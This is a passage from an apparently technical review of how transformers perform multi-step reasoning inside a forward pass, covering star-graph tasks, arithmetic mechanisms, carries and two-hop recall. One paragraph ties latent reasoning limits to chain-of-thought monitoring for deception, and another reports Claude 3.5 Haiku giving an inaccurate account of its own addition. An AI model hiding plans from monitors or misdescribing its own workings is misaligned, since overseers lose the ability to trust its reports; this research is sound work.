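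Ma and Sojoudi's proof about training covers only the second layer of their two-layer model, with the first layer fixed in advance, and doesn't apply to the deeper models that look ahead. Even in the two-layer case, some situations take much longer to learn than others. The hardest are those where the current node has an edge back to the node the search came from. Both heads then add to that node's score, so the model may turn back while it still has an unvisited child. In their experiment, the model needed about 500 times as much training to get the last of these cases right as for all the others.

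## Star-shaped graphs and the multi-step strategies that training fails to find

A transformer with enough layers to perform a chain of lookups can still fail to learn how. This failure is especially clear on star-shaped graphs, because the chain is the only information the model can use.

### A choice with no local clues

In a star graph, branches of equal length extend from a single center, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. Suppose the center is 7, the goal is 4, and the shuffled edges are 9→4, 7→2, 1→8, 7→5, 2→9 and 5→1. The answer is 2, because the branch 7→2→9→4 ends at the goal, while the other branch, 7→5→1→8, ends at 8.

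Nodes 2 and 5 each have one edge in from the center and one edge out, so counting edges or avoiding leaves doesn't separate them. Their labels are random and don't help either. To tell them apart, the model has to connect one of them to the goal through every edge in between. If it guesses among the center's neighbors, it is right 1/k of the time, where k is the number of branches.

The star's depth is the number of edges in each branch, which here is also the lookahead. At depth m, working back from the goal takes m − 1 lookups and involves no choices. The six-layer tree model described earlier makes up to five such lookups, so a model of that size should have enough layers for depth 6.

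### The Clever Hans shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) to show a weakness in next-token training. Their models had to write the whole path from the center to the goal. They trained a small transformer and Mamba, a non-transformer model, from scratch, and fine-tuned the larger GPT-2. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one fixed size. The models fit their training data perfectly, but their accuracy on new graphs of the same size was about 1/k. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this happened even on graphs with two branches of five nodes each, counting the center (a depth of 4).

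Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving a model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Once the model has node 2, it can predict 9 by looking up the only edge that leaves 2. This works for every node after the first, without using the goal. They call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. To check for it, they gave trained models a random neighbor of the center as the first node. On most graphs, the models followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

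Because of the shortcut, the model can learn the full chain only from the first node. A chain with one wrong step usually gives a wrong first node, so the training signal doesn't reflect which other steps were right. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, only one of 100,000 combinations would work. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

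Two changes to training supported this account. The first had the models write the path from the goal to the center, and even those trained from scratch learned it. The second replaced the earlier path nodes with uninformative tokens, which made the shortcut impossible. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but models did learn the task on some of the easier graphs, starting with the nodes closest to the goal.

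Frydenlund argues that the shortcut is not the main problem. Small models learned some star graphs while the shortcut was still available, as long as the goal during training could be any node on the branch. A nearby goal requires only part of the chain, so the models learn the chain in pieces. But only 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a fixed set of training graphs and more node labels, as in the original experiments.

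In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the models first had to list each branch's first node together with its end. They could identify both but usually couldn't match them, even though following a branch from its first node involves no choices. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is putting the branch together, rather than planning.

### How deep models get on the answer alone

In April 2026, a research team published experiments that removed the shortcut by having models output only the first node, which left no later nodes to predict. The team wanted to find the limits of latent reasoning, which is reasoning inside a forward pass with no intermediate steps written out. These limits matter for AI safety because developers can monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of deception, but this works only if the model needs to write its plans down.

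The stars had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches, and the team trained a separate model for each combination of depth and number of branches. To compare them, they computed

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. A model "reaches" a depth if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. This can be a low bar. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26% correct is enough.

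The team trained the small transformer, which had eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, from scratch on 100,000 graphs for each combination. The other models were pretrained language models. The team fine-tuned four from Alibaba's Qwen family on 2,000 or 10,000 graphs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100. The table shows the number of branch counts, out of five, at which each model beat chance. A dash means the team reported no result.

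| Model after training | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Almost every score behind this table is close to 0 or 1, so when one of these models scores better than chance, it has nearly always solved the task. Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but gets only two levels deeper.

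A lack of layers can't explain why the small transformer failed at depth 4, because working back from the goal takes only three lookups at that depth. Versions with 16 or 32 layers, more heads or greater width failed there too.

The team couldn't fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so they prompted it to give only the answer. It reached depth 5 without examples and depth 7 with three solved examples in the prompt, but it didn't solve every problem at the depths it reached. Even with the examples, its average skill was 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6, and at depth 8 it was no better than chance. The version they tested dates from March 2026, so newer models may get further.

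### Two stages of learning

The models first learned to name any neighbor of the center, which takes a single lookup and raises accuracy to 1/k. Accuracy then either stayed there or jumped to nearly perfect. The jump fits the argument that a partly correct chain earns no credit. In the small transformer's failed runs, the loss kept falling on the training graphs but rose on new ones, which suggests that the model was memorizing examples.

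Extra branches and extra depth cause problems at different stages. More branches generally slowed the first stage, and with ten branches the small transformer never completed it, even at depth 3. The language models always completed this stage and failed only in the second, as depth increased. The total size of the graph mattered much less. GPT-4o solved stars with ten branches of depth 3, which have 31 nodes, but failed on stars with two branches of depth 6, which have 13.

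Results near the limit were irregular. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but not with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. There is no obvious reason why four branches would be harder than both three and five, so whether a run near the limit finds the strategy may depend partly on luck. The exact maximum depths are therefore less informative than the general pattern.

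Trainin and colleagues also saw two jumps in next-token models that wrote the whole path. They attribute the first jump to learning single-edge lookups and the second, which came after a long plateau, to learning the full lookahead. Their diffusion models, which can fill in the path from the goal backward, learned the task after only the first jump.

### Finding a strategy and running it

The April 2026 team also tested whether a model could use its strategy at depths it had not trained on. For each base model, they took the version trained on the hardest stars it had solved and tested it at depths 3 to 10. These versions were almost perfect on shallower stars, and all except Qwen2.5-7B beat chance on deeper ones.

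Models trained at depth 5 still beat chance at depths of up to 8, whereas every model trained directly at depth 6 was left guessing. The larger models could evidently execute a strategy at depth 6, but they could not discover it when trained at that depth on right and wrong answers alone.

Their errors suggest how the strategy works and where it fails. On deeper stars, several models scored well below chance, so they weren't just guessing among the center's neighbors. Many of their wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, such as 9 instead of 2 in the example at the start of this section. These errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes and never appeared in models still in the first stage.

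A backward chain that stops too early would produce this error. A model trained at depth 3 needs two lookups to get from the goal to the answer. If it also makes two lookups on a star of depth 5, it ends up on the correct branch but two edges short of the answer. More capable models made a smaller share of these errors, and the team suspects that these models learn several strategies at once.

The small transformer's attention patterns also suggest that it works backward from the goal. With four or five branches, the last position attended to the goal in the early layers and then to edges closer and closer to the center. With two branches there was no clear pattern, possibly because the model can then follow either branch and choose the other if the first doesn't end at the goal. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than the activation swaps in the tree model.

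### Writing the steps and then removing them

The task became easy for the language models when the team trained them to write the nodes from the goal back to the answer. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth 20. The small transformer solved most of the settings but failed completely on a few with five or ten branches. Writing each node takes one lookup, and training gives the model the correct node at each step, so it no longer has to discover the whole chain at once.

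The team then tried to turn the written steps back into latent ones. They started with a small transformer that wrote the full backward path, and removed the written nodes one at a time, beginning at the goal. They retrained the model after each removal, until it wrote only the answer.

With two branches, this raised the small transformer's limit from depth 3 to depth 6, but at depth 7 its accuracy was zero, which is worse than guessing. With three, four or five branches it still failed beyond depth 3, and with ten it failed at every depth. The team attributes these failures to the model's limited capacity. The number of layers doesn't obviously explain them, since depth 7 takes six lookups and the model has eight layers.

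Compressing the steps can help a model find a strategy that fits in its layers, but it can't make a longer strategy fit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that a model trained this way answers in one pass, so it has the same theoretical limit as a model that never learned to write the steps.

Written steps also help less when they run in the wrong direction. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained four-layer models to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a root. Training paths had three to six edges, and test paths had up to twelve. A model that wrote the path forward from the root did well on the training lengths but was the worst of the five models on longer paths. The first step requires lookahead, and the model chose it partly by counting the edges at the root's neighbors. When Cheng and Zhang changed those counts but kept the correct path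 the same, the model's accuracy changed sharply.

After reading the problem, the two best models in that comparison fed their final vector back in as the next input for six rounds, without writing anything. This gave them more sequential steps than a single pass allows. To study one of these models, Cheng and Zhang swapped in vectors from a matched graph in which the other node was reachable. An early swap could change the answer if the two graphs differed near the root, but only swaps in later rounds did so if they differed further away. This suggests that the model searches outward from the root over successive rounds. It learned to do this without seeing any written steps, but its training included paths of several lengths.

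### Why mixed depths help

The limits of 3 to 5 seem to conflict with the results of Saparov and colleagues, whose six-layer models handled lookaheads of up to 20 without generating intermediate steps. The most important difference is probably their mix of short and long training problems, which Frydenlund also credits. If every training graph has depth 6, training includes no problems of intermediate difficulty between naming a neighbor and completing the whole chain.

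The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times as many graphs as the small transformer saw, but more data alone is probably not enough, since Frydenlund's small models saw 100 million fresh examples of one fixed size and still failed with two branches of depth 4. Saparov and colleagues' main model could also attend to later positions, which probably helped. Frydenlund's models learned some stars of a fixed size when each branch's edges appeared in order from the center outward, so that no position needed information from a later one.

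Training at a single depth can also succeed if the model gets more feedback. Trainin and colleagues provided this by having their models predict the graph description as well as the answer. The depth limits from April 2026 therefore apply to training on the answer alone, not to everything a transformer can learn to do in one pass.

It is also unclear how far these results apply beyond star graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which Nagarajan co-wrote, describes the task as a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for next-token learning. Ordinary text contains easier problems and local clues that star graphs lack. These could help a model build up a long chain or make one unnecessary.

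### Predicting further ahead

Several other remedies change what the model predicts during training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On stars with two branches of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training graphs. At test time, the models still generated one token at a time.

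To explain this, they analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer on stars where each branch has only a middle node and an end node. The extra output reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the end node, which is the goal, so it trains that layer to attend to the goal regardless of what the second layer is doing. The second layer can then learn a single backward lookup from the goal. In ordinary training, the first layer gets its feedback only through the second, so neither layer gets a clear signal until the other has learned its part.

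Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every step, where the Clever Hans shortcut doesn't work. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction began to learn these trees, but in most settings they were still less accurate than models trained to predict further ahead. Predicting further ahead must therefore have some benefit besides removing the shortcut.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a different training target. Their model learns to produce final-layer vectors from which a small helper network, given the next token, can predict the next vector. With 200,000 training graphs of a single size, it solved nearly all stars with two branches of depth 9, five of depth 4 or seven of depth 6. Models that predicted several tokens at once did not do this well on all three. The helper network is not needed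 after training, so the finished transformer still has to choose the first node in one ordinary forward pass.

Better training signals don't always make success reliable. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that some diffusion models find the backward order on star graphs while others stall, depending on their random starting weights.

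## Arithmetic by many partial rules

In arithmetic, many simple rules each narrow down the answer, whereas in a star graph only the full chain helps a model find it. The answer to 226 − 68, for example, must be even, end in 8 and lie near 160. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic by combining many such rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Other researchers have since found signs of a more orderly method, at least for addition.

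### From the operands to the last position

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each problem had two numbers and one of the four basic operations. All four models represent numbers up to some limit as single tokens (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B), and the problems stayed within that limit. "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens long, and the model has to produce 158 as one token in a single forward pass, so it can't write the units first and then use them to work out the tens.

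To find the parts that matter, the team patched one attention head or MLP at a time, using activations from other problems such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, the computation has three stages:

1. The first MLP processes the numbers and the operator at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads each copy information from one of those positions to the last position, which holds the "=" sign.
3. The MLPs in the middle and later layers turn this information into an answer.

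Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

The team then tested whether these parts, which they call a circuit, are enough by themselves. They replaced the activations of everything else with averages and computed

faithfulness = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_model − N_none)

where N is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, and N_none is its value when every component is averaged. The result was 0.96 on average across the four operations. This measure is generous to near misses. A circuit that ranks 158 just below 157 still gets almost full marks, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right.

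An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is the sum of their contributions:

MLP output = Σ (activation of neuron n) · v(n)

The activation depends on the problem, while the vector v(n) is fixed and can raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others, so the team analyzed each operation separately.

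### How weak rules single out 158

One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. It can select a specific answer, such as 158, only in combination with other neurons.

The table shows how this could work. The rules and points are invented, and real neurons add different amounts to different numbers.

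| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Even | Ends in 3 or 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Many numbers satisfy each rule, but only 158 satisfies all four. If the rule for even numbers didn't activate, though, 158 would only tie with 153.

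*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists rules based on ranges of values, remainders after division by some number, digit patterns, and identical operands. For division, some neurons also promote a small set of possible results. A neuron can take part in more than one rule.

### Rules that feed other rules

Nikankin and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic, such as the neuron for answers between 150 and 180, responds to a pattern in both operands and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. An indirect heuristic responds to only one operand, and its output often encodes information for later layers rather than an answer.

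Chaining comes from the indirect rules. A neuron that detects an even first operand can't favor any answer, because whether the answer is even also depends on the second operand. A later neuron has to combine the two facts. The tree model also passes results from layer to layer, but each of its steps is an exact lookup, whereas a step here may give only a rough indication. Nikankin and colleagues inferred this role from the indirect neurons' outputs and did not trace which later neurons use them.

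Researchers have traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognizable meaning. In one path for 36 + 59, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In another path, which handles the last digits, a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". Together, the two paths favor 95.

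When the researchers suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91, though 6 + 6 ends in 2, so doubling the remaining digit does not fully explain the last digit of the answer.

There is also a mathematical reason for the intermediate step. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each operand and is active when the total is above zero. Writing f(a, b) for this total,

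f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't detect that a sum is exactly 5. A model made of such features first needs some for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, and can then collect their results in a later layer.

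The combination features are also useful outside written sums. The one for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model incorrectly said that it had added the units and carried the 1, as taught in school.

### What happens when rules are removed

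Nikankin and colleagues classified each neuron by comparing the problems on which it contributed most with the problems a given rule should cover. They counted the neuron as following the rule if the overlap was above 60%. By this criterion, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The threshold allows for a loose fit, and the team chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns. They acknowledge that these human categories may differ from the model's own.

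Experiments that switch neurons off provide stronger evidence. In the first experiment, the team removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on problems the rule does not cover. Many answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Some neurons also don't respond to all the problems their rule should cover, so removing them doesn't affect the problems they miss.

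In the second experiment, the team worked out which rules should apply to each problem and removed neurons belonging to those rules. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. The classification therefore predicts which neurons a given problem depends on. This is better evidence for the rules than the 91% figure.

A model that combines partial rules in this way could get a problem wrong because too few rules apply, or because the rules that do apply give the right answer too little support. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons added less to the score of the correct answer. This suggests that the errors come from weak support rather than missing rules, though both the difference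 and the sample were small.

### How the rules build up during training

The team tracked the rules through training using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had published. The team examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons that follow rules in the finished model took on those rules gradually. At each earlier stage, those already following their rules accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all rule-following neurons. The other neurons following rules at that stage mattered less and slowly fell out of use.

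Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the model does not seem to have relied on a different method that the rules later replaced. The analysis can't rule out such a method before step 23,000. The arithmetic rules built up gradually, whereas the star-graph models' accuracy stayed at chance and then jumped. A partial set of arithmetic rules improves the model's guesses, so training can reward each new rule.

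### The Othello comparison

Researchers have also described a small transformer trained on the board game Othello as a bag of heuristics. The model receives only a list of moves and predicts a legal next one. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time after training on synthetic games. Later work found neurons that track the board through specific rules. In an example cited by *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This rule doesn't account for who owned B4 and C4 before, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons detect arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. The analysis could not exclude a more compact algorithm alongside the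 rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be enough for predicting legal moves in a board game, but no heuristic is likely to cover all results in arithmetic.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more orderly account of addition. The idea comes from research on small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that some of these models represent numbers as points on circles and add them by adding angles, a method now called the Clock algorithm. Others use a different method, called Pizza, so even a one-layer transformer can solve this task in more than one way.

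Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but a model can use several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 360° · a/T. The table shows the steps for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
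| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The circle with period 100 could in principle determine the last two digits by itself. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. Neighboring numbers are much farther apart on the circles with shorter periods.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles and along a straight line, which together they call a generalized helix. To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran it on a problem with one operand changed, then restored only the part of the original operand's activation that the helix describes. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34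 when they restored the whole activation and 6.13 when they used a standard method to compress the activation to the same number of dimensions as the helix.

In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the MLPs combine the two helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the number helix captured less of the information GPT-J uses for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. The Clock may therefore be one of several methods the models use together.

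This account is closer to the bag of heuristics than it first appears. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to numbers ending in 3 or 8 follows a wave with period 5. A neuron that responds to a range of values could be following part of a longer wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but consider them only one part of the mechanism. Finding neurons with recognizable rules doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. It matters more whether neurons with the same period work as a group.

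### Twenty-eight neurons that share the work

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. They began with questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months. When the team copied the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14.

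The two steps can fail separately. The team took some questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied the model's intermediate result into an addition problem. The model then gave the correct sum in 63% of these tests. In those cases it had done the addition but failed to convert the sum to a month, which is the kind of error to expect when one step of a chain depends on another.

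The addition happens mostly in the MLP of layer 18, where the team identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own part of the residual stream, so the groups don't interfere with each other. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector whose angle corresponds to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, so no single neuron has to compute that angle. The period-2 group has just two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed both, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

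These results favor the orderly account for addition in this model. The answer depends on many partial contributions, but these are divided systematically among the neurons. A later section considers whether such voting counts as search. The evidence covers one model and mainly one layer. The remaining errors were concentrated in sums of two large numbers, so the team probably missed some neurons with long periods. They also had to amplify the periodic features to ten times their normal strength to change the model's answer, which suggests that other computations affect the answer too.

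Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't fit the periodic account, such as one that promotes numbers beginning with 95. Subtraction, multiplication and division use many neurons of their own, and nobody has shown that these operations are split into parts the way addition is. The term "bag of heuristics" probably understates how organized addition is, but it may be a fair description of the other operations.

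In a third line of work, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and confirms their role by intervening on them. This finding is compatible with periodic features, since the last digit of a number repeats with period 10.

### Carries in longer numbers

All of these accounts are clearest when the answer is a single token. The model writes a longer answer as several tokens from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so it has to anticipate any carry from the columns to the right before it writes the first digit.

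When a model computes 347 + 256 = 603 one digit at a time, it writes the hundreds digit first. The hundreds add up to 5, so the first digit is 5 or 6, depending on whether the tens produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 13, so both columns produce a carry and the first digit is 6. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look only one column ahead. That is enough for most columns when adding two numbers, but not when the next column adds up to 9, as it does here. Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more columns become ambiguous.

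*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which the model takes account of all the columns but keeps the carry as a continuous quantity with some noise. At a given position, this "carry potential" is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 256, Φ is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, which gives a carry of 1. But if noise lowers it by just 0.04, it rounds down to 0 and the model writes 5 instead of 6. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

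Both explanations predict mistakes on borderline carries, and larger models make many of them. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error explained 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

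- **Close carries.** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, counting any carry into that column.
- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted by one or more places.

Close-carry errors were largely independent, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p gets a problem with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15. With a 2% error rate on each, the model would get only about 74% of such sums right. A long computation can therefore also fail often because it has many steps, even if each step is fairly reliable.

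The models write long answers over many passes, and some can reason before they answer, so these results don't directly test what happens in a single pass. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A calculator largely removes the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining mistakes came mainly from not using the code or copying the result incorrectly.

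Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 problems. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 66.6% right when both numbers had at most two digits and 26.5% when both had three. For two-digit multiplication, the carry account from *The Shape of Addition* fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate, but the wrong answers differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average.

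When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A model that tracks parity separately from the exact digit could make such errors, which fits both the periodic account and the bag of heuristics. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models. The parity pattern was also weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested.

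### Splitting numbers into tokens

The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which errors it makes. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. Bie and colleagues found that it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over. The models that use one token per digit avoid leftovers, but they made more misalignment errors overall.

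How numbers are split into tokens also affects which method a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer determines whether periodic structure emerges in models trained on addition from scratch. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models with one token per digit, because methods like written subtraction depend on handling the digits separately.

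A suitable format can lead a small model to represent carries explicitly. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer trained on multiplication writes a space before each digit of the answer. It stores the carry in its activations at the space and uses them to predict the next digit, much as the tree model uses register tokens as working memory. The carry values lie along a ring in the model's activations. The paper attributes the contrast with large pretrained models to those models' training data, which "never forced a systematic carry".

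## Joining two remembered facts without writing the first one down

A language model may answer correctly when asked who Barack Obama's wife is or when Michelle Obama was born, but get the date wrong when asked when Barack Obama's wife was born, unless it writes her name first. The chain has only two steps, fewer than the tree model takes, but the facts are in the language model's weights instead of the prompt.

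### Two hops and a bridge

Researchers call this a two-hop question, because it takes two facts to answer:

Barack Obama → wife → **Michelle Obama** → born in → 1964

Michelle Obama is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. The model can't look up her birth year until it has identified her, so the two lookups have to happen in order.

Later layers can attend to facts given as edges in the prompt, but a remembered fact is available only in the layers whose weights store it. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores Michelle Obama's birth year in layers 8 to 12. It can use that fact if it identifies her by layer 7, but not if it identifies her only in layer 20, because a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. To join the two facts, the model has to identify the bridge entity (here, Michelle Obama) early enough or store the second fact again in a later layer.

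### The standard account

Most researchers have assumed that the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers use it to look up the answer. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. On average, across questions the model answered correctly, the bridge entity was most visible in layers between those where the starting item and the answer were most visible.

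The mechanism is easier to see in small transformers trained on invented facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied one with eight layers. Its input had three tokens, which for the example above would be "Barack Obama", "wife" and "born". After layer 5, the logit lens showed the bridge at the position of "wife" and the second relation at the position of "born". The upper layers then combined the two into an answer.

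Wang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the bridge by replacing the vector at "wife" with one from a run with a different relation and counting how often the answer changed. The replacement rarely changed the answer early in training, but came to change it often as the model learned to answer questions it had not seen.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, replaced the model's representation of the bridge entity with its representation of the same entity from another fact. In the example, this would mean replacing Michelle Obama as "Barack Obama's wife" with Michelle Obama as "Malia Obama's mother". If the model still outputs 1964, it represents her the same way whichever fact she comes from. The success rate of these swaps and the accuracy on new questions rose together during training.

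Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that, in earlier patching studies, pretrained models answered more multi-hop questions correctly when researchers copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one. We would expect this if the bridge often appears too late, since the copy gives it more layers to pass through.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

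Liu and colleagues doubt that the layers generally follow the order of the hops. They tested Llama 3-8B and the older GPT-J on questions with two to four hops from a benchmark of real-world facts. To find out which entity an activation encodes, they copied the activation into a second prompt that makes the model describe an entity, then read the description.

On four-hop questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject's position only from layer 5.6. At the last token, the items in the chain became readable in reverse order, with the third appearing at layer 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

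They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including ones that belong to later hops, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the answer. In this account, what the early layers recall at the last token acts as a tentative guess. To measure this guess's influence, they replaced activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early activations at the last tokens did more damage than disturbing those at the subject. Disturbing the early last-token activations did much less damage in Llama 3-8B, the stronger model.

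Llama 3-8B answered 609 two-hop questions correctly but got another 420 wrong, even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately. Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to weak early recall of the later facts or to weak extraction in the deeper layers.

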